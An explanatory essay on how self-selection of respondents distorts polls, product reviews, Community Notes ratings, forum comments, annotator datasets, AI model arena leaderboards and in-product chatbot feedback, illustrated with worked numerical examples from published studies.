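Gelman and colleagues compared two Pew polls, one from September in which Obama led by 51 to 42 per cent and one from just after the debate in which the candidates tied at 46 per cent. Between the two polls, the share of respondents who recalled voting for Obama in 2008 fell from 47 to 42 per cent, while the share who recalled voting for his opponent, John McCain, rose from 32 to 37. Since votes cast in 2008 could not have changed, either people's memories had shifted along with their opinions or Pew had reached a different mix of people. The two polls had no respondents in common,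 so there was no way to tell which from the figures.

To find out, the researchers needed to follow individuals, so they ran a survey on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform during the last 45 days of the campaign. Players received no invitation and had to find the survey on the home page each day and click on it. On a player's first visit, the researchers asked for age, sex, race, education, state, party, political outlook and 2008 vote. After that, they asked only a few questions a day, always including who the player would vote for.

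A total of 345,858 people took part. The main analysis covers the 83,283 who had answered at least once before the debate, and who averaged about four interviews each. They were very unrepresentative of the electorate, since 93 per cent were men and two thirds were under 30. The researchers estimated support for Obama within small groups of similar people and then averaged the estimates, weighting each group by its share of the 2008 electorate, a method known as multilevel regression and poststratification.

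When the groups were defined by demographics and state, as most pollsters would define them, Obama's support dropped by six points in the four days after the debate, matching the drop in the media polls. But Democrats had also become much less likely than Republicans to take the survey, which suggests that the drop came from a change in who answered rather than a mass change of heart. Even among white male college graduates aged 30 to 44 in California, a larger share of respondents were Republicans after the debate than before it.

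The researchers then added party, political outlook and 2008 vote to the definition of the groups. The six-point drop shrank to between two and three points, and Obama kept his lead throughout the campaign. More generally, the extra adjustment removed more than half of the swings that remained after adjusting for demographics.

They also looked at 12,425 people who had answered both in the week before the debate and in the week after it. After weighting these people to match the electorate, they estimated that 3 per cent of voters had changed their answer, mostly independents, moderates and people who hadn't voted in 2008. The most common change was from Obama to "other", which included the undecided. Only 0.5 per cent had switched from Obama to Romney, and 0.2 per cent from Romney to Obama.

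This analysis assumes that, within each group, the people who stopped answering resembled those who kept answering. If the Democrats who stopped answering were the ones who had lost faith in Obama, the adjustment would have counted loyal Democrats in their place and hidden a real loss of support.

A panel that most members keep answering is much less exposed to changes in who responds. The RAND American Life Panel paid its members two dollars per interview and had a response rate of about 80 per cent, compared with under 10 per cent for a typical Pew poll. RAND asked the same 3,666 people its election questions every week. Among supporters of the two main candidates, Obama's share fell from 55 to 48 per cent in the Pew polls. In the RAND panel, it never fell below 51 per cent after the debate, close to the Xbox estimate of 50.

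The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference, because RAND asked people to state the percentage chance that they would vote for each candidate, while Pew asked them to choose one. But two panels with very different members and methods both showed that Obama had kept at least half of the two-party vote, which is hard to reconcile with his collapse in the ordinary polls.

Reluctance to answer polls might also be a sign that someone won't vote. If so, the drop in the polls would have been a useful warning about the election even though it measured opinion poorly. Gelman and colleagues consider this speculative and point out that the shortage of Democrats was brief. By the third debate, as many Democrats were taking the Xbox survey as before the first debate.

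### Convention bounces and party loyalty

US presidential candidates usually rise in the polls after their party's convention. In July 2016, Hillary Clinton led Donald Trump by 15 points in a Reuters/Ipsos poll before the Republican convention and trailed him by 2 points in another afterwards. Between the two polls, the share of respondents who were Democrats also fell from 53 to 46 per cent, while the share who were Republicans rose from 38 to 43 per cent.

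If each party's supporters backed their own candidate by a margin of 90 points in both polls, the new mix of respondents alone would have cut Clinton's lead by about 11 points, nearly two thirds of the 17-point swing. After the Democratic convention, more Democrats responded and Clinton's numbers recovered.

This is weaker evidence than the Xbox study because each poll reached different people and recorded their party and their candidate at the same time. Some respondents may have started calling themselves Republicans because the convention had won them over to Trump. Adjusting for party would then remove a real change of opinion from the results. If people always named the party of the candidate they currently preferred, the adjusted results would stay flat whatever happened in the campaign. The Xbox researchers avoided this problem by using the party that people had named before the debate.

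Evidence is mixed on how stable party loyalty is. Democrats made up 37 to 39 per cent of voters in exit polls for every presidential election from 1984 to 2012. When Gelman and colleagues repeated their analysis with only first-time interviews, in which people gave their party and their candidate together, the results were similar to those from the panel. But Gallup's figure for Americans who were Republicans or leaned that way rose from 41 per cent in early April 2016 to 47 per cent in late May. Many people may have changed their allegiance in those six weeks, but Gallup interviews different people each time, so a change in who answered could also have produced the rise.

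Chooi's calculations for the 2024 election study showed that self-selection persisted, but they measure how far the sample was from the result, not whether the sample shifted with the news. The Xbox researchers knew each respondent's party and past vote from before the event that might have moved them. An analyst needs the same information to tell whether a swing in a recent campaign was real.

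## Reviews, community fact-checks and comment threads

A product review usually comes with only a user name and a date, without the background information that the Xbox researchers collected. Its writer chose to buy the product and then to write about it, two choices that most people did not make.

A reviewer's response propensity in the formula for observed shares is therefore the chance of buying multiplied by the chance that a buyer writes a review. If a novelist's fans are ten times as likely as other readers to buy a new book in its first week, and three times as likely to review it once they have it, each fan counts thirty times as much as any other reader in that week's average. Besides selection, *Online Reviews*, a survey of this research by Bondi and Rossi, lists price, the buyer's expectations and strategic distortions such as fake reviews as influences on ratings.

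### Early buyers

*Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews* (Li and Hitt, 2007) models how the choice to buy can make ratings fall. Each consumer in the model has a view of the features that anyone can check before buying, such as a book's author or a film's cast, but learns how good the product is only after buying it. People who like the visible features most buy first. If they also tend to enjoy the product more than others would, the early ratings are too high, even though every reviewer is honest.

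average error of the first ratings = ρ × σ × d

Here ρ is the correlation between liking the visible features and enjoying the product, and σ is the standard deviation of the ratings that all consumers would give. d is early buyers' average liking for the visible features minus the average for all consumers, measured in standard deviations of that liking. In the model, liking is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the keenest 40 per cent buy first, their average is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for all consumers, so d is about 1. With a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of one star, the first ratings are about half a star too high.

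Later shoppers in the model take the average rating at face value. When the early average is high, some of them buy a book that doesn't suit them, and their disappointed reviews pull the average below the level where it eventually settles. Shoppers like them then see the lower average and don't buy the book, so the ratings recover. If shoppers allowed for the early reviewers' enthusiasm, ratings would still fall, but not below their eventual level.

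Li and Hitt tested this on Amazon reviews of 2,203 hardback books published between January 2000 and February 2004. They followed each book's running average rating until the paperback appeared or data collection ended. The average fell for 71 per cent of the books, rose for 18 per cent and showed no clear trend for 11 per cent. The best-fitting curve for all the books started at about 4.3 stars and settled at 3.9, with half of the fall in the first four and a half weeks.

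Leaving out each book's first five reviews, which might have come from the author's friends, made almost no difference. Ratings were more likely to fall if the author had already published many hardbacks and so presumably had more fans waiting. For 427 books, the average rating also dipped and then recovered. It was typically about 0.16 stars below its long-run level from the sixth week to the nineteenth.

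This is only indirect evidence that the pool of reviewers changed, because Li and Hitt did not measure reviewers' tastes. The trends for single books are also less certain than they appear from the percentages. A running average includes all earlier reviews, so if the first few happen to be unusually favorable, the average can decline for a long time afterward.

Literary prizes offer a cleaner comparison, since a prize enlarges a book's audience on a known date without changing the text. The University of Chicago Magazine's *Reading into reviews* describes a study by Balázs Kovács and Amanda Sharkey of 64 books on Goodreads, a website where readers rate books. Half the books had won an award and half had only been shortlisted. Dawn reports that the winners' ratings fell by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale over the next two years, while the shortlisted books' ratings stayed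 fairly steady.

Kovács and Sharkey argue that a prize attracts more readers whose tastes don't match the book. A prize may also raise expectations, so that someone who would have read the book anyway judges it more harshly. Either effect would leave the winner ranked below a runner-up that had the same rating before the prize.

### The decision to write

If Amazon's reviewers became harsher from one year to the next, every book's ratings would seem to fall as the book aged. Godes and Silva (2012), in *Sequential and Temporal Dynamics of Online Opinion*, controlled for the calendar date and found that ratings rose, on average, the longer a book had been available. They also found that each review's rating was lower, on average, than the one before, after controlling for time and for differences between books and between reviewers.

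Controlling for differences between reviewers rules out that later reviewers are stricter with every book, but they may still be a worse match for this one. Godes and Silva found support for one possible reason: when earlier reviewers differ greatly from one another, shoppers struggle to judge whose opinion applies to them, and more reviews can lead to more bad purchases.

Existing ratings also affect which buyers write. *Online Product Opinions* (Moe and Schweidel, 2012) modelled both whether customers posted a rating and what rating they gave. Favourable earlier ratings encouraged people to post, and unfavourable ones discouraged them. Infrequent posters tended to go along with the existing ratings, while frequent posters tended to depart from them. In simulations, two groups of customers with the same median opinion could produce substantially different ratings over time because a core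 of activists posted increasingly negative opinions. A shopper would then see an apparent difference in quality between two products whose typical customers were equally satisfied.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Influences Customers' Online Comments* summarises research on ratings that 2,436 people gave to 200 products at an online retailer. People tended to rate products they either loved or hated. More of the positive, less involved customers posted ratings when existing ratings agreed. When ratings conflicted, those customers kept quiet, and more involved and critical customers posted instead.

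The more involved customers also rated products lower than they privately judged them, in order to stand out. Persuading every customer to post would add the silent customers' ratings but would not stop this exaggeration. The ratings don't include private opinions, so any estimate of how much of a decline comes from silence and how much from exaggeration depends on a statistical model's assumptions.

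### Products in the wrong order

A ranking can be wrong even when every group of raters agrees on the right order. Suppose novices give film A 4.2 stars and film B 4.0, while experienced viewers, who are stricter, give A 3.7 and B 3.5. Both groups prefer A, but if experienced viewers give 80 per cent of A's ratings and only 20 per cent of B's, A averages 3.8 stars and B averages 3.9.

Bondi, Rossi and Stevens (2025), in *The Good, the Bad and the Picky*, found this pattern on the film sites IMDb and MovieLens. They measured experience by the number of ratings a user had posted. Experienced users chose better films on average, judging by outside measures such as Academy Awards, but they rated more than 98 per cent of films lower than novices did. Correcting for this reversed the order of more than 8 per cent of the pairs of films compared, and the corrected ratings agreed better with the outside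 measures.

Self-selection can also favour a flawed product. Someone who buys a book despite its obvious faults probably has a strong taste for that kind of book. *Alone, Together*, a study of Goodreads ratings, argues that this gives lower-quality and more polarising books an advantage. If only lovers of experimental fiction buy an experimental novel, it may outscore a better book that all sorts of people try.

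Ratings sometimes fall for reasons other than a change of raters. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes comparing AI models whose versions never changed. Visitors can reject both answers as bad. For the same pair of models, the share of votes rejecting both rose by 1.7 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024.

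Among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, the share rose by 1.9 points a month, so new voters can't fully explain the rise. The researchers identified voters by network address, which several people may share. In 2024, the stronger model's share of clear wins showed no trend, so people were rejecting more answers without changing which model they preferred.

### Fact-checks that lose their status

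In Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write notes that correct or explain misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note to all users only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The algorithm recalculates as ratings arrive, so a note can appear and later disappear.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 437,396 notes with 35 million ratings from about 583,000 people. X displayed 10 per cent of the notes, and 30.2 per cent of those later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes on posts about politics or health were more likely to disappear than other notes, while notes on science or the economy were less likely.

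The algorithm counts a rating as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and predicts it with this formula:

predicted rating = general average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

It estimates all these values from the ratings. Viewpoints and slants can be positive or negative, and a rater whose viewpoint has the same sign as the note's slant should rate the note higher.

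Suppose the general average is 0.2, and two groups of raters with zero leniency have viewpoints of +1 and −1. If both groups rate a note as helpful, the note must have a helpfulness of 0.8 and no slant. If one group rates it as helpful and the other as not helpful, the ratings fit a helpfulness of 0.3 and a slant of 0.5 in the first group's direction. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic rule for displaying a note, which requires helpfulness above 0.4 and a slant strictly between −0.5 and 0.5. The note that divided the groups would meet neither condition.

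The real algorithm also penalises large values, and it penalises helpfulness five times as heavily as slant. A note's helpfulness score therefore rises mainly when shared viewpoints can't explain its ratings. This partly corrects for self-selection, since ratings from only a note's natural supporters raise that score by a limited amount. But the correction works only as far as a single number can describe a person's viewpoint, and it needs ratings from people on the other side too.

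To investigate why notes came down, Chuai and colleagues classed raters by how closely their past ratings resembled those of the note's author. They measured similarity between people by fitting a model that describes each person by 200 numbers instead of one. Pairs who gave the same rating to a note had an average similarity of 0.136, and pairs who gave opposite ratings averaged −0.097. Raters whose similarity to the author was above 0.136 counted as similar, those below −0.097 as dissimilar, and the rest as general.

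The researchers then used an interrupted time series, a method that estimates the trend before and after an event and measures the jump when it happens. They divided the four hours before and after a note's display into quarter-hours. The number of ratings per quarter-hour jumped by 39 per cent at display. The jump was 90 per cent for notes that later disappeared and 17 per cent for notes that stayed up. They also measured the change in upvotes minus downvotes per quarter-hour:

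| Raters | Share of all ratings in the eight hours | Change for notes that stayed up | Change for notes that later disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the author | 26.5% | +0.09 | +0.30 |
| General | 65.6% | +0.07 | +0.29 |
| Dissimilar to the author | 7.9% | −0.01 | −0.08 |

The balance of votes on a note can change even if nobody's opinion does. If two dissimilar raters approve of a note in 15 minutes and four reject it, the balance is −2. If twice as many raters arrive in the same time with the same mix of opinions, the balance is −4. Showing a note under a post probably also changes who rates it, because contributors who would never have looked for it now see it.

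The analysis compares ratings of the same note before and after display, but not ratings by the same person. It shows that ratings shifted as soon as notes were displayed, but not whether different people arrived, the same people became more partisan, or some people voted strategically to bring notes down. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation. They also fitted their similarity scores to nearly all the ratings, including those made after display, so the labels partly reflect the behaviour they are meant to explain. Comparing how each person rates displayed and undisplayed notes would help to separate a change of raters from a change in their behaviour.

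The researchers also reran X's algorithm without some of the ratings that arrived after display. When they removed ratings from both similar and dissimilar raters, the helpfulness scores of the disappeared notes rose substantially and those of the stable notes fell slightly. When they removed only ratings from dissimilar raters, scores rose for both kinds of note, but rose more for the disappeared notes.

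Dissimilar raters therefore helped lower the notes' scores, but removing a group that tends to vote against notes would probably have raised the scores anyway. The researchers report the change in scores, not how many notes would have stayed up. The ratings made before the notes were displayed may also have been the unrepresentative ones, in which case the later raters corrected a mistake. Chuai and colleagues consider partisan or strategic voting more likely, because earlier research found that the algorithm generally selects accurate notes. But the notes that disappeared could be exceptions.

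Simulations show that raters' choice of what to rate and strategic voting can each keep helpful notes from appearing. Truong and colleagues ran X's algorithm on ratings from simulated people with preset opinions. When honest raters mostly chose notes that shared their slant, the algorithm withheld more of the helpful notes, and a larger share of the notes it published were unhelpful. Both problems shrank when raters mostly chose notes with the opposite slant. In a separate simulation, about 12 per cent of raters voting down every helpful note was enough to stop all helpful notes from appearing.

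### Who comments on what

*Online Political Debates* (D'Amico and Tabellini, 2022) analysed 8.3 million comments on r/politics, Reddit's main political forum, from the last five months of the 2016 US presidential campaign. Reddit didn't tailor the forum's posts to individual users, so differences in what people commented on reflected their own choices.

The researchers identified 20,725 Trump supporters and 5,740 Clinton supporters from their activity in forums devoted to the candidates. On r/politics, both groups commented on the same news outlets in similar proportions, but they chose different stories. Trump supporters wrote an average of 70 per cent of the partisan comments on the story when the commenter was a Trump supporter, and 46 per cent when the commenter was a Clinton supporter.

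About a quarter of the stories drew comments from Trump supporters but none from Clinton supporters, and for another quarter the reverse was true. These one-sided stories contained only about a tenth of each group's comments. Many threads were very short, so some would have been one-sided by chance.

Scandals and bad polls divided the groups in a more predictable way. After adjusting for how often each group commented on general news, supporters were 30 per cent less likely than independents to comment on bad news about their own candidate and 30 per cent more likely to comment on bad news about the opponent. If both sides commented equally often on general news, about 65 per cent of the partisan comments on a scandal would come from the other candidate's supporters. Someone who read a thread about a Trump scandal and another about a Clinton scandal might conclude that the forum's users disliked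 both candidates.

The supporters also changed how they wrote. When commenting on a scandal about their own candidate, they were more likely than independents to bring up the opponent's scandals. A difference in tone between two threads can therefore come both from a change in who comments and from a change in what the same people write.

Counting comments also gives more weight to people who write more. On r/politics, Clinton supporters averaged about 99 comments each and Trump supporters about 43. Trump supporters made up 78 per cent of the identified partisans but wrote 61 per cent of the comments from that group.

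There is less evidence about people who read without commenting. The r/politics forum had about 3 million subscribers in 2016, but only 287,000 people commented during the study. Political outlets that attracted more comments there also tended to get more page views from a representative sample of US internet users (a correlation of 0.79), so commenters and readers favoured similar outlets. But the partisan split was between stories within an outlet, and the people who comment on a particular story may still differ from those who read it.

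Votes on comments can also make a forum's preferences look inconsistent. Mellody's *Whether groups value agreement or dissent depends on the strength of consensus* analysed 6.8 million comments from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was in the wrong. Comments that went against the consensus scored 9 per cent lower than comments that agreed with it when the consensus was very weak, 30 per cent higher when it was of average strength, and 22 per cent lower when it was very strong.

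Mellody suggests that a group first builds a consensus, then tests it, and finally wants to settle the matter. But comment scores don't show who voted, and people who open a thread in its first few minutes may differ from those who arrive after a verdict has formed.

Research on reviews, notes and comments mostly measures biased or shifting averages, and little of it tests for cycles. A star average or a helpfulness score, like a Bradley–Terry score, can't show a cycle. A researcher could look for cycles in film ratings by taking the people who rated both films in a pair and counting how many rated each one higher. Different people have seen each pair, so selection could produce a cycle here, as it did in the council's polls.

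## Annotators and users who judge AI outputs

People who rate films choose only what to watch and whether to rate it, while people who judge AI answers may also decide whether to join a project, which tasks to take, which items to skip and when to stop. On public sites and in chatbots, the person judging an answer usually also wrote the question. Each of these decisions can depend on the topic, so each can change who responds.

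### Joining a project

In *Framing Effect*, August, Oliveira and colleagues (2018) tested whether the wording of an invitation changes who accepts it. They used LabintheWild, a website where unpaid volunteers take short psychological tests. When a volunteer finished one of five tests, the results page advertised two more, each with a slogan picked at random. For one advertised test, "Support research on the way we think!" drew 2.9 per cent of the people who saw it, while "Do you think like others?" drew 11.5 per cent.

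The researchers also checked whether the slogans attracted different people. People who came through slogans promising self-knowledge rated boredom higher as a motive (3.6 out of 5) than people who came through slogans about fun or about comparing oneself with others (3.1). Ages and genders did not differ significantly between slogans, so checking only those would have missed the difference in motive. Earlier research had found that bored volunteers are more likely to drop out or ignore instructions.

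The difference in motives was small. Everyone in the experiment had just finished another test, so people who dislike such tests were already missing from the sample. The slogans also varied the appeal of a test but not its topic.

The terms of an offer also affect which paid workers accept it. August and colleagues cite an experiment by Hsieh and Kocielnik on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Some workers saw a brainstorming task that paid a fixed sum, and others saw one that paid through a lottery. The lottery attracted people who came up with more ideas.

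Researchers could test the effect of topic in a similar way by advertising the same labelling job under several topics and comparing the resulting judgements. Such experiments on Mechanical Turk, or on Prolific, a platform that recruits paid research participants, are hard to find. The closest evidence is the web-panel experiment on guns and crime, where the announced topic made almost no difference to who took part. The same may be true of paid annotators, but that is a guess from a different setting.

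### Choosing tasks, skipping items and dropping out

For *Hotter and Colder*, Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson (2025) had 170 volunteers label Icelandic blog comments. The work was divided into 25 tasks, each with a single question, such as whether a comment was sarcastic or contained hate speech. Most volunteers came from Facebook groups, where the advertisements stressed the value of training AI models to detect hate speech and toxic behaviour. Volunteers could skip comments, and the researchers told them to take only the tasks they were comfortable with. Nobody was paid, though one participant would win a prize.

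The researchers prepared 1,200 comments for every task. The volunteers supplied about 2,900 labels on whether comments were positive or negative, 2,000 on toxicity and 1,500 on hate speech, but fewer than 400 each on disgust and contempt. The advertisements may have attracted people who cared mainly about hate speech. The tasks also appeared in a fixed order, and participation fell for the later ones, so people may have got tired. Friðriksdóttir and colleagues suggest shuffling the order for each volunteer. That would spread the fatigue evenly across tasks, but people who cared mainly about hate speech could still pick that task and skip the rest.

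Half of the volunteers gave fewer than 28 labels, while the average was 114, so a few people gave a large share of the labels. A handful of them could have supplied most of the labels on a task with fewer than 400. Friðriksdóttir and colleagues warn of possible annotator bias in these tasks, but they did not measure whether volunteers who continued judged comments differently from those who stopped. Comparing tasks is also difficult because the researchers assigned only 100 comments to all 25 tasks. An apparent contradiction between the labels for contempt and those for toxicity could come from different comments, different volunteers or both.

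A model trained on such data can pick up the habits of the people who contributed most of it. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, examined three datasets in which paid workers wrote questions or sentences to test language understanding. In one of them, five of the 132 workers wrote about 70 per cent of the questions. The researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognise the most productive workers from their writing alone, and it performed well on that dataset.

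They then trained the model on some workers' questions and tested it on questions by others. On a set of science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than when the same workers appeared in both training and test data. To check whether the new workers had simply written harder questions, the researchers held out each of the most productive workers' questions in turn, then moved 10 to 30 per cent of them into the training data. In two of the datasets, accuracy on the worker's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points. If the questions had simply been harder, a few examples would not have helped so much. In the third dataset, which had over 400,000 examples, accuracy barely changed.

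These workers wrote text instead of judging it, and the models are old, so the numbers don't apply to preference data. But a similar problem could arise there. If three people supply most of the verdicts on poetry, a model may learn what those three like, and a test that uses their verdicts will not reveal the problem. Geva and colleagues recommend testing on annotators who contributed nothing to the training data.

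Researchers can track dropout more easily than self-selection at recruitment. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK, recruited through Prolific, talked to AI models about politics. Between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of participants dropped out after being assigned to a condition, with some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. By Groves and Couper's formula, losing 3.5 per cent of a group can shift a percentage by at most 3.5 points, even if everyone who left would have given the opposite answer to everyone who stayed. Researchers can't usually calculate such a limit for recruitment bias, because they seldom know how many people saw the advertisement and ignored it.

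### People who write their own questions

In ordinary annotation, the developer chooses the questions. When raters choose their own, the topics vary with the rater, and separating the effects of the two requires information about the rater. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected that information from 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recruited through Prolific.

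Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values, then had six conversations with AI models. Two could be about anything, two had to be about something important to the participant, and two about something controversial. Up to four of the 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

Software sorted 70 per cent of the opening messages into 22 topics, and the rest fitted none. For each topic, the researchers estimated how the chance of raising it varied with gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion, allowing for the type of conversation. Of these estimates, 11 per cent passed a significance test that about 1 per cent would pass by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Older people talked more about elections and travel, and people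 born in the US asked about abortion more often than people born in any other region.

The groups still overlapped a great deal. Kirk and colleagues also looked at small clusters of nearly identical messages, and in 84 per cent of them the people were at least as varied as a random draw of participants. In one cluster, seven religious people and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. Even within such clusters, people preferred different answers, so their disagreement could not come only from asking about different things.

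The models' ranking depended on the type of conversation and on which participants were sampled. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in the free conversations, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. Llama-7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher in Africa.

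Some of this movement is noise. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 participants, the top ten models were almost tied. The regional rankings also reflect what people talked about, not only which models they preferred. The researchers give the example that if men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 has little knowledge of them, men will appear to dislike GPT-4. They reduced this problem by using the same number of each type of conversation from every participant, but a controversial conversation could still be about abortion in one country and land ownership in another.

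They also simulated a small panel choosing one model for everybody. In the US data, a panel of 100 men tended to choose models that the population rated lower than those chosen by a representative panel of 100. A panel of 100 white participants did at least as well as a representative one for the population as a whole, but worse for people who weren't white. No model suited most people. The most popular one in the US had only a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others.

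Later datasets have far more votes but often much less information about the voters. The largest come from public arenas.

### Topics and voters in public arenas

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 votes that Arena collected between April and July 2025. About 30 per cent concerned programming and AI. Jung and colleagues take these questions as a sign that software developers and AI practitioners are overrepresented. More than 1,000 votes were on plain greetings such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner in 79 per cent of these, even though the answers often hardly differed. Another 205 were on versions of a popular test question about how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry".

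The researchers ranked the models in each of 53 categories and compared each ranking with the overall one, using a correlation that equals 1 when two orders are identical. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance, but 0.70 for the visible parts of websites and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1, from a Chinese developer, ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics.

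Votes alone can't show whether better answers or different voters are behind such a reversal. Suppose programmers ask only about code and novelists ask only about fiction. Model X beats model Y in 70 per cent of votes on code and 40 per cent of votes on fiction. Two very different situations would produce those figures:

| Chance that X beats Y | Programmers judging code | Programmers judging fiction | Novelists judging code | Novelists judging fiction |
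|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question matters | 70% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Only the voter matters | 70% | 70% | 40% | 40% |

The arena records only the first and last columns of figures, which are the same in both rows. A novelist who wants help with website code needs the figures in the third column, where the best choice is X if only the question matters and Y if only the voter matters.

MiniMax-M1 rose to first place in voters' mathematics rankings, probably in large part because its mathematics was better. Jung and colleagues had two other AI models check answers to problems that have a definite solution, and MiniMax-M1 ranked fourth for accuracy. Style may explain the rest of its rise, because voters chose the correct answer only 74 per cent of the time when one answer was right and the other wrong.

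Political questions have no agreed correct answers. Kimi K2, another Chinese model, ranked 16 places lower on political and historical disputes than it did overall, though this is based on a small number of votes. It took sides more often than any other model, so voters may have disliked its answers for taking a side at all or for taking a side the voters opposed. Jung and colleagues warn that a change in who votes could change the rankings even if the models stayed the same, though they did not observe this.

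An arena has some protection that the council's three polls lacked. The site normally pairs models at random, so on average every pair gets the same mix of visitors, rather than programmers judging one pair and novelists another. Topic-dependent selection can still make the rankings for code and fiction disagree.

This protection weakens when models are added and removed. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena had quietly withdrawn 205 of 243 public models, and they argue that such removals can violate the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose model A was compared with B while most visitors were programmers, and A was then removed. If B was compared with C only later, when most visitors were students, any comparison of A with C would combine programmers' opinions of A and B with students' opinions of B and C.

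Visitors can also choose the models, as on compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) report that 19 per cent of compar:IA's votes with a clear winner came from pairs that the user had selected. If programmers tend to compare two coding models and students tend to compare two famous chatbots, a different group of people judges each pair.

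By February 2026, compar:IA had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe the platform's users as self-selected and more interested in AI and digital tools than the general public. Outreach through schools and universities adds to this skew. About 32 per cent of the prompts concern natural science, technology and education, while 30 per cent of those on Arena concern programming and AI. Because compar:IA may publish any prompt, users are often reluctant to ask about work or confidential matters.

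The site requires no account and collects no demographic information. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't tell whether a particular group of users accounts for a result, or reweight the votes to match the population. The data that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed have no user identifiers either, so nobody can check whether one person's votes are consistent.

Their study of formatting shows how this limits what can be learned. In votes cast after a single question, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 30 per cent higher odds of winning. In votes cast after a longer conversation, the advantage was 7 per cent. People may care less about formatting once they have seen more of what a model can do, or the longer conversations may come from different people with different questions, since users decide whether to continue. Zilinskas and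 colleagues found much the same gap after allowing for subject matter, which makes topic a less likely explanation but does not rule out differences between the people.

They also compared compar:IA's ranking with Arena's and found a rank correlation of 0.79 across the 49 models on both sites. The correlation was 0.78 when they used only Arena's French-language ranking, which covered 40 of the models. Language alone therefore probably doesn't explain why the sites disagree, which leaves differences in topics, voters and how each site runs the models.

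The mix of voters on compar:IA may soon change. Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through a national digital skills programme. If many of them vote, the ranking could shift as though French users had changed their minds, even if none had. This effect would be separate from the rise in individual voters' standards that researchers have found on Arena.

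Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, which developers can use for training. When they experimentally raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. That test draws on the kinds of questions Arena visitors ask, so the gain shows that the model had adapted to those visitors, but not that it had improved for other people. Some of the researchers disclose that they had submitted models to Arena for the AI company Cohere, so they had a stake in how the site treats developers.

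### Ratings inside products

Most people who use a chatbot never rate its answers. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reports that explicit feedback often covers less than a few per cent of interactions. People tend to give feedback when an answer delights them or, far more often, when something goes wrong.

The two researchers, who work at Cisco, cite a deployed system where only 34 per cent of the feedback was positive, although they put the true share of satisfactory answers at 83 per cent. The 83 per cent is an estimate from an earlier document describing their own correction method. If it is right, unhappy users were about 9.5 times as likely to respond as happy ones. For example, 0.5 per cent of happy users and 4.7 per cent of unhappy users might have pressed a button, for an overall response rate of 1.2 per cent.

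The ratio may also differ between topics. Suppose 83 per cent of answers are satisfactory for both coding and recipes, but dissatisfied programmers are 9.5 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, while dissatisfied cooks are only twice as likely. The company would then see 34 per cent approval for coding and 71 per cent for recipes, and might assign engineers to fix a difference in quality that doesn't exist.

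Morandi and Viswanathan simulated user feedback on a public dataset, using GPT-4 scores as a proxy for the true quality of answers. The share of positive feedback differed from the true share of good answers by 25 to 43 percentage points. They chose the response rates themselves, so the result shows how large the error can be under plausible conditions but doesn't measure it in any real product.

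ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The user knows what the question was for, but has no obligation to read both answers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to identify careless users, in which the two answers come from different models, one of them stronger. They assume that

chance of choosing the stronger model = ½ + attentiveness × (the stronger model's true win rate − ½)

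where attentiveness runs from 0 to 1. If the true win rate is 70 per cent, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 70 per cent of the time, and someone who clicks at random chooses it 50 per cent of the time. The developer can estimate each user's attentiveness from past choices and train only on the answers of attentive users.

In their analysis and tests, Cai and Li assume that the true win rate is the same for every user, but it can vary by topic. A careful user might write mostly about poetry, where the stronger model wins only 55 per cent of the time. The formula would then give an attentiveness of 0.25, because 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.55, and the developer might discard that user's votes as careless. A careful user with unusual tastes, who chooses the stronger model only 30 per cent of the time, would get an attentiveness of zero, the same as someone who clicks at random. Filtering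 for quality could therefore remove votes on whole topics or votes that reflect minority tastes. Cai and Li say that equal win rates are plausible when users ask about similar things, and that otherwise a developer could group users or take their prompts into account.

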